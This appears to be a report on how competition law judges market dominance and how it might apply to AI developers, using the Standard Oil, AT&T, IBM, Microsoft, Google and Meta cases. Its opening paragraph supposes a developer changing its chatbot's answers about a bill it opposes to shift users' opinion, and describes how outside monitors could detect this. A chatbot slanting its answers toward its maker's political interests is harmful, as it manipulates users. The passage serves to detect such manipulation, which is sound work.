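Cultural influence would become an effective veto only if it affected rule-making. The clearest evidence would be a sequence in which a developer altered its model's answers about a bill it opposed, support for the bill then fell among its users, and legislators dropped the bill because of that fall. An outside group could watch for changed answers fairly cheaply by asking every major chatbot the same questions about pending AI bills each week and recording when developers announced their positions. If one model's answers changed suddenly soon after its developer announced a position, and rival models' answers did not, that would be a reason to investigate, although the change might only reflect new arguments in the news.

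## How competition law tests for dominance, and its use on AI developers

Competition authorities can demand internal records that outside researchers lack, and courts have been deciding for more than a century which firms are dominant. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Union's highest court described dominance as economic strength that lets a firm act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. That definition does not require independence from regulators, so a firm could be legally dominant without being able to block any rules. Dominance is lawful in itself in both the EU and the United States. A firm breaks the law only if it abuses its position, or gains or keeps it by unfairly shutting out rivals.

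### Defining the market

Competition lawyers define a market by working out which products customers would accept as substitutes. The standard method, introduced by the US Justice Department in 1982, is the SSNIP test, named after a "small but significant non-transitory increase in price". An analyst takes a narrow group of products, imagines that one company sells all of them, and estimates whether that company would profit from a lasting price rise of about 5 percent. If it would, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, the analyst adds the product that most of them would switch to and repeats the calculation.

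Suppose a million people each pay $20 a month for a coding assistant, and serving each of them costs $8. A single company selling all the assistants would earn $12 a month per customer. At $21 it would earn $13, so it would profit from the rise if it kept at least 923,077 customers. The share it could afford to lose, called the critical loss, is 7.7 percent:

critical loss = price rise / (price rise + margin) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) = 0.077

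If 5 percent would cancel and go back to writing code by hand, coding assistants are a market of their own. If 12 percent would move to general chatbots, the analyst has to include chatbots in the market too, and a company that sells only coding assistants will have a smaller market share.

The test can mislead when the current price is above or below the competitive level. In 1956 the US Supreme Court ruled that du Pont, which made about three-quarters of the country's cellophane, had no monopoly because customers could switch to other wrapping materials. Many economists consider this a mistake, because a monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, and at that price even poor substitutes look like good ones. AI subscriptions could produce the opposite error. If a developer sells below cost to attract customers, few would leave if the price rose by 5 percent, so the test would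 define the market too narrowly and might make the developer look dominant.

### Free chatbots

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so an analyst can't test how they would respond to a 5 percent price rise. The analyst could imagine a charge of $1 a month instead, but many users would refuse to pay anything, so their refusal would be weak evidence that close alternatives exist. In its 2024 guidance on market definition, the European Commission allows for a different test, based on a small, lasting fall in quality. For a chatbot, this might be a cut from 20 free messages a day to 19. Message limits are easy to count, but accuracy, privacy and advertising have no common unit. A developer can also cut the allowance in the same week that it improves the model, which makes it hard to tell whether quality fell overall.

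US courts do not have to use either calculation. Since *Brown Shoe* (1962) they have also relied on practical signs, such as whether the industry treats some products as a separate category and whether those products have their own uses and customers. Chatbots have their own rankings and subscriptions, but people also ask them many questions they would once have typed into a search engine.

Whether OpenAI looks dominant depends heavily on whether chatbots and search engines are counted in the same market. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google handled more than 90 percent of general searches in the country. ABC Money's *CMA analyses feedback on proposed Google search user choice requirement* (2026) notes that this total included AI queries that draw on web search. By that count, ChatGPT is a small challenger. Elon Musk's companies, which are suing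 OpenAI in Texas, count only chatbots and call OpenAI a monopolist.

### How large a share is large enough

In US law, monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. A plaintiff can prove it directly, for example by showing that a firm kept its prices well above the competitive level for years. More often, the plaintiff shows that the firm has a high share of a market that rivals cannot easily enter or expand in. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1945 that 90 percent was enough, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was certainly too little. European courts and legislators have set lower starting points:

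| Law | Share held by one firm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, section 2 | Usually about 70% or more | The plaintiff must still prove barriers to entry or expansion |
| EU competition law (*AKZO*, 1991) | 50% | Courts presume dominance unless there are exceptional circumstances |
| German Competition Act, section 18 | 40% | The authority may presume dominance, and the firm can try to disprove it |

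Whether a developer is treated as dominant could depend on which law applies. Menlo estimates that Anthropic had 40 percent of US API spending in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. If its shares in Germany were the same, and model APIs were a properly defined market, the German presumption of dominance would have applied in both years and the EU presumption only in 2026. A US court would probably require a higher share than either of these. The a16z survey would point to OpenAI instead of Anthropic, so an authority would have to collect its own sales data before relying on any of these thresholds.

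German law also lets the authority presume that up to three firms are dominant together if their combined share reaches 50 percent, or up to five firms if it reaches two-thirds. Anthropic and OpenAI, with 86 percent of Menlo's total, would then have to show that they really compete with each other. Their repeated changes of position would help them show this.

Courts can also discount a high market share in a young industry. In 2013 the EU's General Court upheld the approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype, although the two companies together had 80 to 90 percent of consumer video calls on Windows computers. The court reasoned that large shares might not last in a fast-growing sector with short innovation cycles. OpenAI could make the same argument about chatbots, but it becomes less convincing the longer ChatGPT remains the most popular chatbot, as it has been since 2022.

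### Laws for firms active in many markets

Competition law traditionally assesses dominance in one market at a time, so it can underestimate a company that is strong in several related markets. Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU have passed laws to address this.

Section 19a of the German Competition Act, in force since 2021, applies to firms of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The Federal Cartel Office considers five factors: whether the firm is dominant in any market, its money and other resources, its presence at several stages of production or in related markets, its access to data, and how far other businesses rely on it to reach suppliers and customers. A firm can qualify without being dominant in any market. The office can then forbid certain practices, such as favouring its own services. By 2024 the office had designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon,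 Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The five criteria would fit a large AI developer well, but the law covers only firms with substantial business in platforms or networks. ChatGPT could qualify if it connects enough users with shops, advertisers and other companies' apps. A developer that mainly sells access to its models through an API would be harder to bring under the law, even if many businesses depended on it.

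The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the CMA to give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The CMA must look at least five years ahead and find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity. The firm must also have a position of strategic significance, which can come from its size, the number of businesses that use its service, its ability to extend its power to other activities, or its influence over how other businesses behave. Its turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. At their current run rates, Anthropic and OpenAI would both pass the worldwide threshold within a year. The requirement for entrenched power is harder to meet, because the leading supplier of AI to businesses has changed within the past year.

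The EU's Digital Markets Act relies mainly on numbers. The European Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or is worth at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- That service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
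- The service has passed both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

OpenAI is worth far more than €75 billion, and ChatGPT's search feature alone has 159.1 million users in the EU. But the feature cannot yet have met the user threshold for the required three years, because OpenAI reported only 41.3 million search users for the half-year to March 2025. The Commission can still designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, but it has to investigate first.

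The law also covers only listed types of service, which include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models. Anthropic could lead the market for model APIs for a decade without meeting these thresholds, unless the Commission treated its API as a cloud service or Claude as a virtual assistant.

### Would military or cultural power count?

| Test | Military power | Cultural power |
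|---|---|---|
| Market share | Only if the authority defines a market for military AI | Only as a number of customers |
| Section 19a | Indirectly, through the money and expertise that contracts bring | Indirectly, through data and control over businesses' access to customers |
| Strategic market status | Very little | Influence over other businesses, such as publishers, but not over users' opinions |
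| Digital Markets Act | No, beyond the revenue it brings | Only as a number of users |

Suppose one developer supplied the only model that could run on a military's classified networks, for $200 million a year. The military might need months to replace the model, but if the developer had $70 billion in revenue, the contract would add less than 0.3 percent to its sales. The contract would barely change the developer's results on any test in the table, unless an authority decided that classified military AI was a separate market. The developer would then have a 100 percent share of that market, though its customer would be a government that can also change the law.

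Some merger laws cover cultural power. British ministers can ask for a review of whether a media merger would leave too few independent voices, as they did when Fox tried to take over Sky. But they can do this only when companies merge, so it would not apply to a chatbot that became influential by attracting users.

Competition law is even less suited to detecting an effective veto. In *Noerr* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that companies do not violate the Sherman Act by lobbying for laws, even if their aim is to hurt competitors. Courts make an exception for sham lobbying meant only to harass a rival. A developer that persuaded Congress to drop a safety bill would therefore usually not be liable under antitrust law, and no antitrust court would need to decide whether the bill would have passed without the developer's lobbying.

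### The suit against Apple and OpenAI

In the most important private case so far, Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas on 25 August 2025. They claimed that Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software shut out rivals such as Grok. In the complaint, xAI (2025) alleged that OpenAI "controls at least 80 percent" of the market for generative AI chatbots. That figure comes from a competitor, and no court has ruled on it.

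Whether the Musk companies' figure is plausible depends on what one counts. In Pew's survey, ChatGPT accounted for about 38 percent of all reported chatbot use (44 points out of 116), which would be too low even for the German presumption of dominance. OpenAI's claim about the time people spend in AI apps would give it 80 percent. Musk's companies can therefore cite OpenAI's publicity to support their figure, but they would have to convince a jury that time is the right measure.

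They would also have to prove that rivals face barriers, which xAI's own quick rise up the Arena rankings makes harder. Their best reply is that training a good model and reaching users are separate problems. Few US adults used Grok, despite its promotion on X, and a place in the iPhone's software might have brought it more users. But people may simply have preferred ChatGPT.

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.'s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reports that he thought the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can end a case without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. According to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*, he said his order was not a judgment on the merits. The order is therefore not evidence for the 80 percent figure.

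On 14 September 2026 Musk's companies settled with Apple. *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that they gave up the right to bring the same claims again and that neither side disclosed the terms. OpenAI asked to see the agreement, but the court refused because it did not consider the settlement relevant to the claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple made any concession about ChatGPT.

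The claims against OpenAI continue. Apple and OpenAI had both argued that their partnership was never exclusive, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Firms Drop Apple Antitrust Suit but Continue Case Against OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI has asked Pittman for summary judgment on that basis. Musk's companies replied on 21 October that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and how far it shut out rivals, according to Koenig's *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (2026). Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported on 26 November that Pittman had not yet ruled on OpenAI's request. He has set a jury trial for 15 March 2027 and expects it to last at most three or four days.

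Even a verdict might not settle whether OpenAI is dominant. Jurors could accept the 80 percent figure and still find for OpenAI if they think the Apple deal left competitors enough room. If OpenAI wins at summary judgment because the deal was not exclusive, the court may never need to determine OpenAI's market share.

### Cases about cooperation

In another private suit, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. If their account was right, OpenAI was the weaker party. The judge threw out the users' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

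In a proposed class action in California, AI users accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. In November 2026 the judge denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Plaintiffs in such a case can win without showing that any one company is dominant, because an agreement between competitors can be illegal even if each of them is small.

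The same rule complicates any plan by developers to slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Getting one would be evidence of the industry's influence, but only weak evidence of any single developer's.

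### Official inquiries

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some say in the developers' decisions, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and for other start-ups to get computing power. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law or that any developer was dominant, and were mostly concerned about the cloud companies' power over developers.

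The CMA began studying foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) in May 2023. In an April 2024 update, it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and warned that these firms could use their existing strength to shape the new markets. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

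The CMA has since dealt with AI mainly through its work on search. Google's strategic market status covers the AI summaries in its search results and its AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant. News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026) reports that the CMA will keep Gemini's exclusion under review because the market's development is uncertain. In September 2026 the CMA proposed that Google offer Android and Chrome users a choice of search services that could include AI assistants, with a reminder every year, and it expected to decide by the end of the year. The proposal would help ChatGPT reach more people, which suggests the CMA sees OpenAI as a useful competitor to Google in search.

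The CMA applies consumer law to some other AI products. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) reminded companies that they must give clear information and fair terms. Those duties apply to any business, dominant or not.

The EU's main decision about ChatGPT also falls outside competition law. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other risks from online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives ChatGPT's figure as 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

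This law comes closer to covering cultural power than any of the competition tests, because it will require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights. But the designation proves only that many people use the service. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), it covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. An investigator worried about a chatbot's influence on opinion would want to examine both. The designation did not make OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which has its own thresholds.

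As of late November 2026, no competition authority is known to have found any frontier developer dominant in AI models. Google and Meta have special status under several of these laws because of other services, such as search, mobile software and social networks. The lack of a finding is only weak evidence that no developer is dominant. Dominance is legal, so authorities rarely have a reason to rule on it until they suspect abuse, and they also work slowly. The CMA took nine months to designate Google in search, a market it had led for two decades. In Ramp's data, Anthropic went from far behind OpenAI to ahead of it in less than nine months.

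## How dominance was identified and contested in other industries

Six American cases give some idea of which signs of dominance are reliable and how long governments take to act on them. The cases against Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft are old enough that historians can compare the government's claims with what happened next. Those against Google and Meta are still on appeal, but a case against an AI developer would resemble them more closely, because both markets changed during the litigation.

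### Standard Oil

By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly 90 percent of American oil. Railways secretly charged it less than they charged other refiners, and it owned most of the pipelines, so its competitors often paid more to move their oil or had to ship it through Standard. Prices were a less reliable sign of dominance. Kerosene became much cheaper as the company grew, and the economist John McGee, who reviewed the trial record for *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), found little support for the popular belief that Standard had sold below cost to ruin its rivals.

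Standard Oil escaped some rules but could not stop others. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust that controlled the group. The same men stayed in charge, and in 1899 they moved control to a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst made public letters showing that a Standard executive had paid an Ohio senator, Joseph Foraker, and written to him about bills the company disliked. But in 1903, when Standard opposed a new federal Bureau of Corporations, President Theodore Roosevelt told reporters that senators had received telegrams from the company against it, and Congress created the bureau within days.

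The bureau's investigation of the railway rates helped the government prepare the lawsuit it filed in November 1906. In May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to break up, and it became 34 firms. Each shareholder received shares in all of them, so the new firms had the same owners, and many of the firms stayed in their old territories for about a decade.

The break-up brought an earlier benefit in refining. William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana company, had found a way to roughly double the gasoline from a barrel of crude oil, but Standard's headquarters had refused to pay for the equipment. The Indiana company built it after the break-up and was soon licensing the process to others.

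Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to about 64 percent by 1911, when it was broken up, largely because new companies, including Gulf and Texaco, had grown up around the Texas oil fields. The break-up was therefore not the only cause of the competition that followed.

An AI developer would resemble Standard Oil if it controlled the computing power its rivals needed. Google comes closest, since it owns a large cloud business and supplies Anthropic, but it has competitors in cloud computing and depends on TSMC for its chips. Standard also kept most of the refining market for over thirty years, much longer than any developer has led in AI.

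### AT&T

Regulators largely accepted AT&T's telephone monopoly. In 1950 it controlled 85 percent of local telephone facilities and 98 percent of long-distance ones, according to Martin Watzinger and colleagues in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). It also made its own equipment and prohibited customers from attaching anyone else's. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private, which suggests that AT&T had little fear of losing customers.

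An appeals court rejected that ban in 1956, and in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, allowed customers to connect other companies' devices. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective box from it before connecting them. The FCC replaced this requirement with a certification scheme in the late 1970s, opening the market for telephones about twenty years after the court ruling.

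The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. In 1953 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, asked the attorney general to postpone the case because the company was managing a nuclear-weapons laboratory and building air-defence missiles. The two sides settled in 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric. The Pentagon's dependence on AT&T probably helped protect the company, although the Eisenhower administration was also friendlier to big business than Truman's, which had brought the case.

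The 1956 decree confined AT&T mainly to regulated telephone service and made it license its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, without charge. To measure the effect, Watzinger and colleagues compared how often other companies' later patents cited AT&T's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree did not cover. Citations of AT&T's patents rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. There was no measurable increase within telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors from reaching customers.

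In 1974 the Justice Department sued again, accusing AT&T of using its local networks to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. AT&T asked Congress for a bill to protect its monopoly, which nearly 200 members sponsored in 1976, but it never passed. In 1981 the Pentagon again urged the Justice Department to drop the case, but this time the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, refused. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms on 1 January 1984.

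AT&T's break-up had clearer results than Standard Oil's. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than half by 1996. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer estimated in 2022 that American patenting in telecommunications rose by about 19 percent after the break-up, and that companies outside the old Bell system were responsible for the increase. Later mergers reversed some of the separation, and by the end of 2006 one company owned AT&T and four of the seven regional companies.

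AT&T's customers usually had no second telephone network to join, whereas a ChatGPT user can open an account with Claude or Gemini in minutes. The AT&T case is more useful as a guide to remedies. A court could order an AI developer to license its patents or even its model weights, but the 1956 decree suggests that rivals would gain little if the developer could still keep them from reaching customers, for example by controlling which assistant comes with a phone.

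### IBM

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 and put the company's share of general-purpose computers at more than 70 percent. It objected that IBM sold hardware, software and support for a single price, which left little room for companies that specialized in just one of them. It also objected that IBM had aimed some low-priced models at particular competitors.

IBM could sometimes keep its own technical standards when the government chose different ones. In 1968 President Johnson ordered that new federal computers be able to use ASCII, a common code for representing letters and numbers. IBM's large machines could exchange data in ASCII but kept using IBM's own code internally, and their successors still do. This is evidence that IBM had a strong position in technical standards, though blocking a law would have shown much more power.

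The trial began in 1975 and took about 700 days in court. On 8 January 1982, the same day he announced the AT&T settlement, Baxter dropped the case as "without merit", leaving the government with no remedy after thirteen years.

IBM nevertheless lost much of its power, and people still disagree about why. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, credits the lawsuit with making the company more careful. In 1969 IBM began to charge separately for software, which allowed an independent software industry to grow. In 1981 it launched its personal computer with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, which it let Microsoft sell to other manufacturers. If IBM had had less to fear from antitrust courts, it might have bought or controlled both suppliers.

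The opposing view is that customers' other choices and changes in technology limited IBM's power. Franklin Fisher, an economist who testified for IBM, argued that the government had defined the market too narrowly and that IBM's share of all data-processing business was much smaller and had been falling for years. IBM also had commercial reasons for its choices. It had decided to change its software pricing before the government sued, though it was already under investigation. It used outside parts in its personal computer to start selling within about a year.

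IBM's experience after 1982 helps separate the two explanations. In 1987, with the lawsuit long over, IBM introduced a new personal computer with a proprietary internal design and asked competitors for royalties to copy it. They developed an alternative instead, and most customers kept buying their machines. By then IBM could not regain control even though the lawsuit no longer restrained it. But its competitors had grown strong while the case was pending or shortly afterwards, so the lawsuit may have helped them at the start.

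The most relevant part of IBM's history for AI developers is that its rivals emerged in a different kind of product, personal computers. Nobody could have predicted their rise from mainframe sales. Similarly, chatbot subscriptions might be a poor guide to who will lead in agents, although today's developers sell both.

### Microsoft

By the late 1990s Microsoft had more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers, and more than 80 percent even with Apple's computers included. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, explained that this share would last because users wanted the system with the most programs and programmers wrote for the system with the most users, so a new competitor would struggle to attract either. A 1997 Microsoft study found that the company could charge $49 for the Windows 98 upgrade but would earn the most revenue at $89.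 Microsoft chose $89, apparently without worrying about what a rival would charge.

Microsoft had less success in politics. In 1999 its lobbyists urged Congress to trim the Justice Department's antitrust budget, but the department's case against the company continued. Its later campaign to have ISO approve its Office file format succeeded only on the second attempt.

The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998, arguing that it had illegally protected Windows from Netscape's web browser, which might have allowed programs to run on any operating system. In June 2000 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered the company to split into one business for Windows and another for its other software. A year later the D.C. Circuit unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly but overturned the break-up, partly because Jackson had discussed the case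 privately with reporters. The Justice Department gave up on a break-up that September and negotiated a settlement.

The settlement, which a new judge approved in November 2002, prohibited Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed rival software. It also required the company to disclose technical information that other programs needed to work with Windows. Preparing this documentation took so long that the court extended parts of the settlement, which expired in 2011.

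The case against Microsoft came too late for Netscape, which had lost most of its users by 2002. Internet Explorer then had about 95 percent of browser use, but Firefox and Chrome reduced its share to around half by 2010. The remedy looks like a failure in the operating system market, where the court had found the monopoly, because Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten personal computers when the decree expired.

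Supporters of the lawsuit say its main effect was to restrain Microsoft, which had nearly all browser users and could have steered them away from Google, then a young search engine. At least one example of this restraint is documented. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista made rival desktop-search programs hard to use, and Microsoft agreed to change it under the decree. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted the company so much that it lost the market for phone software to Android.

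Critics reply that phones and online services would have made Windows less important anyway. Google reached users through the web, and Apple's iPhone didn't depend on Windows programs. Gates also had an obvious reason to blame the government for his company's failure in phones. The two explanations are compatible, since new technology gave competitors an opportunity and the decree may have stopped Microsoft from blocking them. It is impossible to measure how much each contributed, because we can't observe what would have happened if Microsoft hadn't been sued.

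An AI developer could gain power similar to Microsoft's with Windows if businesses built thousands of agents that worked only on its platform. At present, many programs can switch AI models with little work, whereas a Windows program needed extensive rewriting to run on an Apple computer. Agents that depend on one developer's permissions and tools are more like Windows programs.

### Google search

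In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google handled about 90 percent of searches in 2020, and it had held most of the market for over a decade. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion for default placements on phones and browsers. Mehta also relied on evidence that Google could raise prices or reduce quality without losing business. It had raised advertising prices in ways advertisers did not notice, and a 2020 internal study had concluded that it could make search significantly worse without losing revenue.

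Evidence that Google could block rules is weaker. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products. A Senate committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta all opposed the bill, so the industry may have been able to block it when no single company could have. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), which covers the Google case, also records an ordinary objection to the bill, that it would make it harder for platforms to protect users' security and privacy.

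The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and another 38 states and territories followed. Judge Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025. No witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it central to the dispute. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But AI had also helped Google, whose American searches rose by 1.5 to 2 percent after it added AI summaries to its results.

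Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He was not convinced that milder remedies would fail, and he found ample evidence that lawful advantages, such as better search results, had also helped Google remain dominant. Google's illegal contracts had not closed Chrome to competitors, and he wrote that separating the browser from Google's systems would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, because a ban could badly hurt the phone makers and small browser companies that depend on the money.

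Judge Mehta prohibited exclusive contracts, limited default deals to one year, and ordered Google to share some of its index of web pages and records of what users click. For five years Google must also supply search results to approved competitors, which can use them for at most 40 percent of their queries in the first year. The judgment lasts six years and covers AI products that answer a wide range of questions, so Google cannot demand exclusive placement for its Gemini app. Mehta restricted a frontier developer's AI business without finding that it dominated AI. He wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to gain power in the chatbot market, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained when it entered the final judgment in December 2025.

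Mehta's findings on chatbots suggest that a large market share may not be enough to show dominance. OpenAI had calculated that it held about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024, more than the 80 percent Elon Musk's companies allege in their lawsuit. Google counted roughly 1.7 billion daily queries across six chatbots in March 2025, of which ChatGPT received 1.2 billion, or about 70 percent. Yet Mehta called the field "highly competitive" because new companies kept entering, investors were funding them heavily, and developers kept overtaking each other in quality. Much of the evidence for this came from Google's executives and expert, who wanted to persuade him that strict remedies were unnecessary. He was also not deciding whether OpenAI was dominant, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning if anyone sued it over its share.

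The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but as of May Google had not had to hand over any data, because a technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the rules for which competitors qualify (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Google objects to sharing any data with AI companies, arguing that they are succeeding without its help. In November the committee told Mehta that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", in which a model uses those results to compose its answers (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). That restriction would make the results much less useful to a chatbot than to an ordinary search engine.

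*US Court's Remedies Not Enough* (Sharma, 2025) argues that the remedies in the Google search case will not open the market while Google can buy default placement for both search and AI, but *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (Melamed, 2025) defends Mehta's refusal to order a break-up. The government has asked the D.C. Circuit to consider banning payments for default placement, and Google wants the whole ruling overturned. The court will hear this appeal and the Meta appeal in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

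Google's history is a good guide to how a chatbot might become hard to displace, since being the default on a billion phones could bring it users whose questions help improve it. That history is less useful for understanding developers such as Anthropic that earn most of their money from businesses, because businesses usually compare suppliers before choosing one.

### Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* explains that this market contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta had by far the largest share, but that share would be weak evidence of monopoly if users thought of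 TikTok and YouTube as alternatives.

The FTC also pointed to Meta's high profits, a supposed decline in quality and users' growing dislike of the company, but this evidence was easy to explain in more than one way. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, Judge James Boasberg said that the profits could have come from better advertising technology, that the apps had improved over time, and that users' opinions may have followed increasingly negative news coverage.

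As with Google, a bill stalled, but there is no proof that Meta stopped it. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. A trade group that includes Meta opposed the bill, as did civil-liberties groups worried about censorship. Snap and X, two of Meta's competitors, supported it.

On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial, Boasberg ruled for Meta. He relied partly on experiments and sudden interruptions, including outages and India's ban on TikTok, according to Kellogg Hansen (2025), the law firm that defended the company. They showed users moving between Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube. Economists summarise such evidence as a diversion ratio:

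diversion ratio = use gained by a rival / use lost by the interrupted service

Suppose an outage stops 100 million hours of Facebook use, and people spend an extra 20 million hours on TikTok and 5 million on Snapchat. The diversion ratios are 20 percent for TikTok and 5 percent for Snapchat, so it would be odd to count Snapchat as a competitor and exclude TikTok. One weakness is that the measure includes loyal users who would have put up with a slightly worse Facebook and left only because it was unavailable. It is still much better evidence than a list of which apps look alike.

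Meta's apps had also changed during the case. The company told the appeals court in August 2026 that friends' posts made up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). A definition based on keeping up with friends may have fit Instagram in 2012 but not in 2025.

The appeal is partly about which date matters. Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove Meta was currently breaking the law or was about to, so past monopoly power was not enough (Skadden, *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025). The FTC argues that he should have considered the market as it was when the agency sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Boasberg's rule could let a company exclude competitors for years and escape a remedy if new ones appeared before the trial, while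 under the FTC's rule a court might order a break-up to fix a problem that had already gone away.

This question matters more for AI than for any of the earlier industries in these cases. The Meta case took almost five years to reach a ruling, while Anthropic overtook OpenAI in two, according to Menlo's figures. If the leading developer of 2023 had been sued, it could well have fallen to second place before the trial.

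### Which indicators were reliable

In each case the government could point to a large market share, but only some of those shares were useful evidence of dominance. Windows kept its share for more than a decade after the lawsuit, and Google was still first in search five years after the government sued. IBM's share of mainframes and Meta's share of "personal social networking" were misleading because customers were turning to products outside those markets. The two groups usually differed in how easily customers could use an alternative. A business in 1998 could not easily run its Windows programs on another system, but a Facebook user could watch videos on TikTok.

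The most persuasive evidence showed a company making its product worse or more expensive without losing business. Microsoft's price study and Google's quality study are good examples because the companies did them for their own use, before they had to defend the results in court. AT&T's ban on harmless attachments is another example. None of this evidence came from market statistics. For AI developers, the equivalent would be internal forecasts of how many customers would leave after a price rise or a cut in usage limits.

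Control of something rivals needed, such as a pipeline, a local telephone line or the default search box on a phone, was also a good sign of dominance. This sign can remain useful even when a product market is changing quickly, because a new competitor may need the same thing. High profits and low prices were much less informative. Meta's profits could also be explained by good engineering, and the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil even though its prices had been falling.

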